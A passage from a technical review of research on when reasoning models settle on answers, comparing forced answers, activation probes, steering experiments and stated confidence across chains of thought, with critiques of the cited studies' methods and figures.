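| Probability | 0.7% | 17% | 86% | 99% |

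All three sentences multiplied the odds by the same factor, but one raised the probability by 69 points and neither of the others raised it by more than 16. Plotting the logarithm of the odds alongside the probability would show whether the boundary is a real turning point or the steep middle of a steady rise. Either would be fast in a chain of 50 or 100 sentences, so the distinction matters mainly for claims that a single step was decisive.

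The paper is also somewhat ambiguous about which answer the rising confidence refers to. Its main definition uses whichever answer currently leads, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer. Under the main definition, the largest increase could belong to an intermediate guess that the model later abandons. This did not happen in the AIME chains used for the next test, since they all gave the final answer when cut at the boundary.

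### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025. They picked a fixed percentage of the numbers at random, raised or lowered each by between 1 and 5, and forced the model to answer again. In one condition, they cut the chain off at the boundary and altered numbers in the remaining text. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

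| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is not fair. When the later numbers changed, the model still had an intact first part, which was enough to produce the answer. When the earlier numbers changed, the model had no intact text, because the researchers had removed the rest of the chain. A better comparison would alter the early numbers and keep the later text. If the model still gave the same answer, the later text would also be enough to produce it.

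The sentence at the boundary probably often states the result. When it does, altering that number changes the answer directly, so we learn little about the calculation before it. Garcia (2026) measured this effect in *The Last Word Often Wins* by giving Qwen2.5-3B written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with errors put in the last third of the steps. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when he removed that line and kept the reasoning.

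Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including a distilled version of R1, mostly copied the wrong answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, copied it 30 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1 percent. Nearly all of these models lacked reasoning training and were reading solutions they had not written, so we cannot assume the percentages apply to gpt-oss-20b. Still, anyone who repeats the number test should treat statements of the answer separately from the reasoning.

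In the last cell of the table, where half of the later numbers were altered, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs, although the intact text before the boundary was sufficient. The later text evidently still affected the answer, so it is more accurate to say that it normally confirms the answer than that it has no effect. The paper cautions that such text could also have uses that forced answers don't measure, such as helping with a follow-up question.

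Training a model to leave out the text after the commitment point could also test whether that text is useful. Parekh and Goyal tried this with distilled models and withheld the reward whenever a probe flagged a chain as continuing after the answer was available. On a set of 131 programming problems, the share of flagged chains fell from 27 to 8 percent. Accuracy at the end of training was 18 percent, compared with 21 percent for ordinary training, a difference of about four problems. The best accuracy during training, measured by sampling, was higher with the new method. The experiment is too small to show whether the removed text had been helping.

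### Working out the answer only when asked

A more basic objection is that a forced answer may show what the model can infer from the text when prompted, which could be more than it had worked out while writing. Cutting a chain doesn't change the model's activations for the text that remains, because they depend only on that text and what came before it. But the closing marker and the stem add several tokens, and the model does more computation at each one. If the text has reached "6,000 divided by 50", the model may do the division only because the stem prompts it for a result.

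Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, offer a partial test. Using only chains that ended in the correct answer, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model could give that answer, then gave the same openings to another model, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how much they could cut from the end of the chain on 150 MATH-500 problems and still get the correct answer.

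| Model that wrote the chain | Removable for the model itself | Removable for the outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 31% |

For R1, the outside reader needed only a little more text than the model did, so R1's forced answers could mostly reflect what any competent reader would conclude from the text. The gap for Qwen3 is much larger, but Qwen3 may simply be better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini, the outside reader, and able to finish a half-written solution that GPT-4o-mini could not. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is also especially good at reading its own style. The larger gap therefore does not establish that Qwen3 had an answer that the text did not reveal.

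Their figures include questions that the models could answer without a chain. On such a question, the shortest opening they tested, a single step, would appear sufficient even if it contained nothing useful. For both QwQ-32B and Qwen3, one step was enough in more than half of the chains. Also testing both readers with an empty chain would show how much of the removable text was never needed.

Other evidence suggests that forced answers reflect more than the text written so far. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for ending chains early and used another model to rate how well each chain, shortened or full, supported its answer. Among correct answers, support was weaker after an early stop than after the full chain in 63 of 64 comparisons. So models often gave the right answer before the text had fully justified it, though some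 of these answers were presumably lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions.

They also examined 40 chains in detail. In about 40 percent of the cases where the forced answer changed between right and wrong, the text kept the same candidate throughout. Either the model's leaning shifted without showing in the text, or the forced answer was unstable. A probe that reads the activations before the closing marker would help distinguish these two explanations.

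### Reactions to the demand to stop

Some reasoning-trained models keep reasoning after a researcher closes their thinking block. Nguyen and colleagues searched the replies for renewed thinking markers and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". They found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's replies when the block was closed early, and in about a fifth of those from a small version of Gemma 4. They found almost none in gpt-oss-20b's replies. This kind of search misclassifies some replies, but those errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Forced answers from gpt-oss-20b are therefore easier to trust than those from Qwen3.5-4B.

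An answer stem that leaves room for only one letter hides this problem. The model cannot write "wait", so it must pick a letter, and the researcher sees what looks like a normal answer. This is a good reason to let the model reply freely on a sample of cuts before using the one-letter stem on the rest.

Interrupting a model's reasoning can lead to worse answers than no reasoning at all. On two sets of questions about facts and common misconceptions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52 percent without thinking and 57 percent with a full chain, but 46 and 47 percent under two methods that stopped the chain early. The interruption itself may have disrupted the model's answer, or the unfinished text may have raised a doubt that the rest of the chain would have resolved.

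The wording of the demand also varies between studies. Parekh and Goyal tell the model "Stop reasoning now" and ask for an answer based on what it has written. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that the user has limited time and the model must answer immediately. The stem beginning "Therefore" implies that the answer already follows from the reasoning. An instruction to rely on the existing text may discourage new calculation, while a mention of time pressure may encourage a guess. These wordings could partly explain differences between the papers' results.

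A simple test is to force the answer at each cut with three or four different phrases and measure how often the answers disagree. The chain up to the cut is the same each time, so any disagreement comes from the wording. If two phrases give different answers at 10 percent of cuts, a switch at 10 percent of steps could occur without any revision. Counting a switch only when it appears under every phrase would remove most of these false changes, though it would also miss some real ones. Researchers can also add the phrase where the chain ended naturally and check the forced answer, which should match the one the model gave by itself.

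Sampling several answers at the same cut provides a similar check for random variation. Nguyen and colleagues cut chains at random points and sampled eight answers at each. They then fitted the closest curve in which accuracy never falls as the chain gets longer, and calculated how large the falls would be from sampling noise alone. The observed falls from earlier to later cuts were larger by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and by 3.6 for gpt-oss-20b on the questions about misconceptions. This shows that models do lose some right answers as the chain continues, although the average effect is small.

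Another test lets the model continue freely from a given point instead of telling it to stop. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measured how often such continuations reach the same answer as the original chain. Correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, so a model's continuations can consistently reach the same wrong answer from early in the chain. If the rate of agreement levels off at the same step where the forced answer settles, the stopping phrase is unlikely to have created the commitment point. If it levels off earlier, the model may already have been likely to reach its answer before it had worked it out, as the Qwen1.5 models were on arithmetic.

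## Reading the answer from the model's activations

Forcing an answer requires interrupting the model. A probe avoids this. It is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from activations that the researcher records while the model writes its chain as usual. Since the probe adds no text, its output cannot depend on how a demand to stop is worded, and the model cannot do one last calculation in response. But the researcher has to train the probe, and its output depends heavily on the training labels.

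### Probes on one token and probes on many

The simplest probe uses the activations at a single token. Call them h, a list of several thousand numbers from one layer. For each answer option, a linear probe has a list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

score of A = w(A) · h + b(A)

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding up the products. The probe turns the four scores into probabilities with the same formula that Boppana and colleagues used for forced answers. During training, the weights change to reduce a loss:

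loss = −log(probability given to the labelled option)

The loss is 0.05 if the probe assigns the labelled option a probability of 95 percent, and 3.0 if it assigns 5 percent. The label is usually the option the model chose at the end of the chain, whether or not it was correct.

Since the answer need not be present at every token, an *attention probe* combines the activations of all the tokens so far. It has one more list of weights, the query q, which scores how relevant each token is:

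weight of token j = e^(q · h(j)) ÷ (sum of e^(q · h) over all tokens so far)

pooled activations = sum over all tokens of (weight of token j × h(j))

The probe then applies the linear formula to the pooled activations. If three tokens have relevance scores of 0, 3 and 0, the middle one gets 91 percent of the weight and nearly determines the result. Training adjusts q along with the probe's other parameters, so the probe learns which tokens matter. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that pooling recovers information that no single position keeps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a larger version that uses several queries and adds up their results.

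Pooling makes the timing less precise. The probe's output at step 40 may depend mostly on a token from step 3, so it could still reflect an answer that the model has since dropped. The probe may also combine clues from different parts of the text that the model has not yet combined.

### Why the final answer can be the wrong label

When a model changes its mind, the final answer is the wrong label for the early part of its chain, as the researcher noticed in the Qwen experiments. Suppose the early activations of 100 training chains show the same lean towards A, but 70 chains end in A and 30 in B. The probe gets the lowest loss by giving A a probability of 70 percent, even if the model would have answered A in all 100 when stopped early. A well-trained probe therefore estimates the outcome forecast rather than the forced answer. If all 100 chains later switched to B, the probe would learn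 to predict B from a lean towards A, so its output would stay at B throughout and would not show the change of mind.

On easy questions, most chains never switch answers, so the probe can learn from them what an early preference looks like and then detect it in the few chains that do switch. This is probably why Boppana and colleagues' probe detected R1's early preference for the Python 2 answer. On hard questions, more chains switch, so the probe's training labels are less reliable.

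Labelling each point with its forced answer solves this problem, but letter preferences can then be mistaken for beliefs, as happened with the failed probes on the small Qwen models. A compromise would be to train the probe only on chains whose forced answer never changed, where both kinds of label agree, and then apply it to the rest. The training chains would mostly come from easy questions, so the probe would need to be checked on hard ones.

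### Probe, forced answer and reader compared

Boppana and colleagues trained one attention probe for each layer of R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, using chains on MMLU-Redux. They trained on openings of random length so that the probes would work at any point in a chain, and tested on 528 other questions. They also applied the same probes, without further training, to 157 questions from GPQA Diamond.

They compared the probes with forced answers and with a reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text so far and had to infer which option the model would choose. They instructed it not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option.

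The best attention probe on R1 predicted the final answer with 88 percent accuracy on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions in the chain. The best linear probe reached 32 percent, and guessing gives 25. Linear probes fail even on a very large model whose answer an attention probe can usually predict, which is one more reason not to draw strong conclusions from their failure on the small Qwen models and Gemma-3.

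These figures are for the layer that did best on the test questions, which inflates them. The effect is probably small, because the best probe that Boppana and colleagues trained on random labels reached only 28 percent. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer using training data alone.

They included the random labels to check that the probes were not working out the answers themselves. This check is weak because nothing can predict random labels on new questions, not even a probe that could solve every question. A better argument is that the probe, a weighted average followed by a weighted sum, is far too simple to answer questions about law or physics.

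On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the start of the chain, while the reader needed much more text. On GPQA Diamond, all three started low and improved together. To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against position in the chain, smoothed the curves, and averaged the difference between their slopes. They call the result the performativity rate.

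| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the reader's accuracy rises steadily from 20 to 95 percent over the chain, while the probe's rises from 75 to 98. The rate is the difference between the two rises, 0.75 − 0.23 = 0.52. A high rate means the reader started far behind and caught up. But if the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the information the probe detected never appeared in the text. The rate of 0.012 for R1 on GPQA Diamond therefore has to be read together with the accuracy curves, which show that the initial gap was also small.

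R1 had some early leaning toward its eventual answer on the hard questions. At the start of the chain, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the eventual answer on about 60 percent of GPQA questions. Two blind guesses would include it on at most 50 percent.

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for gpt-oss. Its probes transferred less well to GPQA, averaging 51 percent accuracy compared with 68 percent for R1. This cannot fully explain the weaker contrast, because forced answers, which need no training, also gave a fairly high rate.

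The size of the gap also depends on Gemini's instructions. Someone who knows what "New World Order" means could probably guess R1's choice before reading any of its reasoning, but the instructions barred Gemini from using such knowledge. The gap therefore measures how much the text itself discloses.

### Model size and two contrasting chains

The probes did better on larger models. The table gives the best probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, averaged over the whole chain.

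| Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B | Distilled 14B | Distilled 32B | R1, 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 64% | 72% | 73% | 88% |

In the 1.5B model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. The gap between probe and reader was smaller in the distilled models, especially early on. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the same question is harder for a smaller model, so it needs its chain more. This is plausible, but the models also differ in training. The 14B and 32B results are less reliable. The probes failed on most layers of the 14B model and behaved erratically on the 32B model, possibly because training was unstable.

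These averages don't show how individual chains differ. In both chains described at the beginning, the probe's confidence reached 90 percent, but R1 kept its answer in the "New World Order" chain and dropped it at step 38 of the Python chain. The Python question was about `print tuple[0]`, a command that Python 3 accepts only with parentheses.

For a while, the probe gave much the same output in both chains, although one answer was settled and the other was about to change, so a high probability at one moment does not show that the model's answer is final.

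### Stopping when the probe is confident

One way to find out how often such late corrections happen is to stop each chain when the probe's confidence reaches a threshold, take the probe's answer, and measure how much accuracy is lost. This only makes sense if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. The probes for R1 were well calibrated on both sets of questions, but those for gpt-oss were overconfident on GPQA Diamond.

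With a threshold of 95 percent, stopping early saved 68 percent of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 percent of its original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the same threshold saved 33 percent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, while a threshold of 80 percent saved half the tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. Boppana and colleagues report in their summary that stopping early saved 61 percent of gpt-oss's tokens on MMLU-Redux, keeping 95 percent of its accuracy, and 26 percent on GPQA, keeping 98 percent.

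Late corrections were therefore uncommon once the probe was very confident, but they did occur. A threshold of 80 percent would have stopped the Python chain on an answer that R1 later rejected. The test also measures only correct answers, so it would miss a change from one wrong answer to another.

### Backtracking and changes in the probe

Boppana and colleagues tested whether R1's "wait" is only a habit of style. If it were, it should appear just as often when the answer is already settled. They had Gemini mark three kinds of *inflection* in each chain: backtracking on an earlier step, realising something new, and reconsidering. They called a chain highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 percent throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 chains were highly confident.

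| Inflections per step, R1 on MMLU-Redux | Highly confident chains | Other chains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Inflections were a little over twice as frequent in the other chains as in the highly confident ones. The pattern was similar in gpt-oss, with 0.053 inflections per step in highly confident chains and 0.096 in the rest. This is decent evidence that written doubts are related to real uncertainty.

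The paper's abstract goes further and says that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but the data do not support that. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that the highly confident chains, where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, contained about 28 percent of all steps and 15 percent of all inflections. The other chains did not all contain large shifts either, since they would include a chain that stayed at 70 percent throughout. The blog post is more accurate in saying that confident responses contain half as many inflections.

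Question difficulty could also explain the link. Hard questions probably produce both more hesitation in the text and lower probe confidence, even if no particular "wait" is related to a change in the answer. A more direct test is whether hesitations and changes in the answer happen at about the same time.

Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the model reconsidered in writing within ten steps of a 20 percent shift in the leading answer's probability. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one, but it showed no such link on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, gpt-oss reconsidered after 59 percent of shifts, compared with 35 percent of other stretches, while on GPQA it reconsidered more often in stretches without a shift. In gpt-oss, the written doubt also seemed to come before the shift in some cases. The results changed considerably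 with the window and threshold used, and Boppana and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent local relationship between shifts and reconsiderations.

As predicted, doubts therefore tend to appear in the same chains as measured shifts, but they don't reliably appear near those shifts within a chain. The probe may partly explain this, because it pools tokens from the entire chain and its output can lag behind a change in the model. If the length of the lag varies, it could hide a real connection between doubts and shifts.

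### Is the probe reading the next word?

When a model is about to write "C", its activations must contain something that produces "C". A probe could detect this and appear to have found the model's answer. To distinguish the next option mentioned from the final answer, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a separate probe to predict each one at the same tokens in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

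The first experiments used single-token probes on a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers, which Qwen3.5-4B solved by writing out its reasoning with its thinking mode off. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one, the probes predicted the next candidate it would mention with 97 percent accuracy. They predicted the final answer with only 22 percent accuracy, compared with 19 percent for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. The probes predicted the final answer well only when the model was about to write it. Their accuracy rose from 18 percent sixteen tokens beforehand to 86 percent one token beforehand.

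Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU questions, using an attention probe over the whole chain so far. They looked only at points where the next letter mentioned was not the final answer. At the better-performing layer, the final-answer probe beat a guess of the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the next-mention probe beat it by 23. Even before the text had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe beat that guess by 40 points.

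On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent. The probe was therefore not just picking out the correct answer from the question, as it might have been on questions that the model got right.

This supports Boppana and colleagues' method, though on a much smaller model. We don't know why the two experiments disagree, because the task, the probe and the positions all differed between them. Han and colleagues tried to run the missing combinations, but their next-mention probes failed to train on the puzzle. They also tried a probe limited to 64 tokens on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A quarter of the way through the chain, it predicted the final letter with 29 percent accuracy, barely above the 27 percent from always guessing the most common letter. One of that experiment's checks failed, so it is only weak evidence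 that a probe may need access to the whole chain.

### Other controls

A probe could also be detecting a token's position in the chain. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a chain a token came from. The best one was right 36 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A probe can use position to help predict any label that tends to change along the chain, such as the forced answer or whether the model has settled, but not the final answer, because that label stays the same throughout a chain.

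To control for token position, one can train a second probe on labels shuffled among tokens at the same position. This probe can learn only what is typical of each position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control for probes that predict whether a hidden state will lead to the right answer when researchers insert it elsewhere. The real probes had a higher AUC than the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they had learned more than the effect of position.

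Changing the order of the options tests for letter preferences. If the correct option moves from B to D, the prediction of a probe that detects the answer should also change from B to D. A preference for one letter can raise the accuracy of a probe trained on final answers only to that letter's share of those answers. That share was probably about 28 percent for R1, so a letter preference cannot explain the probe's 88 percent accuracy.

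Testing a probe on a new task helps check whether it relies on features specific to the task it was trained on. Probes trained on R1's activations for MMLU-Redux also worked on GPQA Diamond, where extra training offered little improvement. When a probe fails on a new task, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the same information differently there.

Probing another model as it reads the same text would show whether the information is specific to the model that wrote it. A researcher would give a model of similar ability the question and part of R1's chain, then train an identical probe on that model's activations to predict R1's answer. If this probe did as well as the one on R1, then R1's activations may contain nothing more than a good model could infer from the text. The test is most useful on questions that R1 gets wrong, because two good models will often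 know the same right answers.

Simple baselines show how much of a probe's accuracy can come from the text alone. *Why2Speak* compared its activation probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies. Before the reasoning began, the probes predicted the model's decision only slightly better than the classifier did, which suggests that much of their early success came from the wording of the prompt. After the reasoning, the probes did far better than the classifier. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) ran probes on a model whose parameters had been reset to random values, and the probes kept about 40 percent of their accuracy, since even an untrained network passes on some information about its input.

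A chain of thought still carries information about the answer after sentences such as "the answer is C" are deleted. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), a model that read chains without these sentences lost little or no accuracy, because the useful information was spread throughout the text.

When a probe finds nothing, researchers need to know whether it could have detected the answer if it were there. Han and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations in their puzzle experiment. The final-answer probe's accuracy was 98 percent with the signal at full strength, 32 percent at a tenth of that strength, and 22 percent with no added signal. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that type, but the model might represent its answer in another form. The same test would have made the early failures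 with Qwen and Gemma-3 easier to interpret.

### Changing the activations

All these controls concern what a probe can predict. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Cox and colleagues often flipped the answers of prompted models by steering, and they also tried this method on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning-trained model. Before the chain of thought began, their probes were considerably weaker than in the prompted models on three of the four tasks. On the anachronisms task, the AUC was still above 0.9, but steering had almost no more effect than a random push of the same size. They suggest that a reasoning-trained model's answer depends more on what it writes. If so, gpt-oss-20b may start with a belief about the answer that doesn't determine its final answer.

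Steering did work for a different kind of decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict, before any visible reasoning, whether the model would call an external tool. Pushing the activations in the direction the probes found changed some of these decisions, and the reasoning tended to change to match. This fits the forced-answer results for Qwen3-4B, which almost never changed its choice of tool while reasoning. Whether to use a tool is often obvious from the request, so the same may not hold for a hard physics question.

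A failed intervention may also mean that the method does not work on that model. Han and colleagues checked for this by steering Qwen3.5-4B just as it was about to write its answer. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from their steering results. A similar check on gpt-oss-20b would make Cox and colleagues' result more informative.

Han and colleagues had more success replacing all the activations at one layer than adding a direction to them. Just before the model named one candidate, they inserted the activations from just before it had named another. The model then named the other candidate 70 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the inserted activations came from a random point. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases. At least in this puzzle, intervention as well as probing can therefore separate what the model is about to mention from what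 it will finally answer.

Researchers can also test a probe by changing the prompt and checking whether the probe's output changes with the model's answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. The size of the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's output, but only 0.22 with the change in the written reasoning. The probe tracked changes in the model's answer better than the text did, though far from perfectly.

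### Settling before the answer is written

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment without training a probe at all. At each token they calculate how likely the model is to continue with a phrase that means yes and with one that means no. Their measure is the difference:

δ = log(probability of the "yes" phrases) − log(probability of the "no" phrases)

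probability of yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−δ))

When δ is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and when it is 2, yes has a probability of 88 percent. The model counts as committed from the first point where its eventual answer leads by at least 2 and does not lose the lead before the answer appears in the text. The *lead time* is the number of tokens from that point until a program can read the answer from the text. Because δ is recalculated at every token, a model that switches answers causes no labelling problem.

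One experiment tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a prompted model, on whether the sum of four numbers is even and whether one pair of numbers has a larger sum than another. The model had to fill in a fixed five-line template with the verdict last. A stricter repeat used templates that a program could always read.

| Task | Average lead time | In the stricter repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 |
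| Even or odd, prompt reworded | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" as the verdict | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead times for even or odd are weak evidence that the model settles on its answer early. In the basic template, the fourth line already gives the sum as "even" or "odd", and the fifth gives the verdict. A lead time of three or four tokens is about the distance between those two words, so the model may have settled only after the text had revealed the answer. The comparison is better evidence. In the main test, the verdict came after 37 tokens and the model settled about 31 tokens before it, so its preference was usually stable almost from the start. The model also settled early on some wrong answers, on average 19 tokens ahead, so the measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

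Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect commitment as it happened. They counted the model as committed once δ was at least 2 in either direction and the last three tokens favoured the same answer. On the even-or-odd questions, the model nearly always met this rule within the first token or so, and the rule predicted the eventual answer only 51 to 52 percent of the time. The model evidently started with a strong preference that was unrelated to its final answer. In the basic version, the preferred answer changed about four times per chain. A measured probability of 88 percent can therefore mean very little at the start of a chain, and commitment in this sense can be identified with certainty only afterwards.

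Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict δ from a single token's activations. With the same template, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values. The linear probes on R1, by contrast, failed to predict the final answer. The very short chains in this experiment may explain part of the difference, but what the probes were trained to predict probably matters too. A token's activations must contain the model's current preference for what to write next, but they need not contain the answer it will eventually reach. When the probes were trained on the other templates and tested on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to 0.44. Probes trained on all three even-or-odd templates together worked well on each, so the information was present in every case but in a somewhat different form.

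### Translating activations into words

Every probe described here chooses from a fixed list of answers. Tools such as Patchscopes, which Han and colleagues mention as an alternative, use the model itself to decode its activations into words. They could help with questions that aren't multiple choice. They might also show whether the model represents a number such as 120 in the coat problem as a candidate answer or only as an intermediate step.

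Cox and colleagues used a simple method to translate the directions their probes had found into the tokens those directions favour. For anachronisms, the top tokens included "impossible", which supports the view that the probe had found a judgement about the sentence and not a plan to answer "no". Other translations were less clear. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction for implausible sentences about sport gave "unlikely", but also "marriage" and "schools".

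If a tool translated activations into whole sentences, such noise would be hard to notice in the fluent prose. The tool could also infer a likely answer from the question rather than read it from the activations. Its translations would therefore need the same checks as a probe's output, especially on questions where the model is about to give a wrong answer that a good reader would not guess.

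## Whether stated doubts and confidence match the measured changes

The fourth measurement, stated confidence, is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. It estimates whether the model's answer is right, whereas outcome forecasts, forced answers and probes estimate which answer the model will give. A model could answer B every time on the coat question and still give itself only a 60 percent chance of being right. The two kinds of measurement should still be related, because evidence that overturns an answer ought to lower confidence in it first.

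### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90 percent confidence in 50 of its answers, and 40 of those are right. It states 60 percent confidence in the other 50, and 30 of those are right. Its confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second, so its average *calibration error* is 5 points, or 0.05.

It could bring that error down to zero by stating 70 percent every time, since it gets 70 of the 100 right. Those statements would be perfectly calibrated but would tell us nothing about which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and the *Brier score*, which counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

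Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 90 or 60 percent | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Always states 70 percent | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

Lower is better for the first two scores, and higher is better for the AUC.

### Confidence along the chain

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with prompted models built on the same four backbones, all with about 32 billion parameters. They asked each model to answer a question, assess its own confidence, and choose one of ten ranges between "almost no chance" and "almost certain". The questions came from six sets, with 1,000 from each. Two sets tested factual knowledge, and the other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

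The reasoning models did better on every score in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. The published results for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B are identical in every column, presumably because of a copying mistake. The result is still clear if one of them is left out, at 27 of 30.

Better knowledge doesn't explain the difference in calibration. On TriviaQA, one of the factual sets, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 73 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 72 percent, but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129, respectively. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the prompted model, put more than 80 percent of its answers in the top two confidence ranges.

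Yoon and colleagues also cut each chain at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level. On one question, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every cut, so counting changes of answer would show no update. Its confidence still changed. It rose when the chain included the fact that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles was mentioned, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

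The Brier scores of the reasoning models improved steadily over the chain of thought, while those of the prompted models showed no consistent trend. This supports the prediction that a reasoning-trained model's confidence becomes a better guide to its accuracy as it writes. The distilled model's scores also improved, so training a model to imitate long chains seems to be enough to produce the effect.

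One experiment tested which parts of the chain mattered. GPT-4.1 edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's chains, and the distilled model then gave its answer and confidence again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Chain given to the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.78 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.76 |
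| Without hedges such as "I think" | 73% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.73 |
| No chain | 70% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.69 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most. The edited chain kept only what supported the final answer, and reading it made the model overconfident. Removing the hedges also made the model overconfident, but its AUC improved. It stated either 95 or 65 percent confidence almost every time, and the answers at 95 percent were mostly right. The hedges therefore affected how high the stated confidence was more than how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

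Stated confidence evidently depends heavily on the text of the chain of thought, so another model given the same text might produce similar numbers. Testing this would show whether R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's stated confidence reflects anything about the model itself.

Prompted models also improved when given examples of slow thinking. Yoon and colleagues gave three sample chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to three of these models, and each model improved on all three scores on both factual sets. GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Adding "Wait" at the end of the chain to make reasoning models write more did not reliably help.

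### Sounding unsure

A model's hesitation during a chain of thought can be inaccurate even if the confidence it states at the end is well calibrated. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this rating with three estimates of the reasoning model's internal confidence in the step. One used token probabilities, another combined these with activations, and the third counted how many of ten new continuations agreed with the step.

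Two of the seven models tested were distilled models, which other researchers had fine-tuned on R1's chains. These two learned to sound much less sure without a matching drop in internal confidence. On SuperGPQA, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training. Its internal confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93 when estimated from activations, but fell from 0.91 to 0.82 when estimated from tokens alone. Llama-3.1-8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly.

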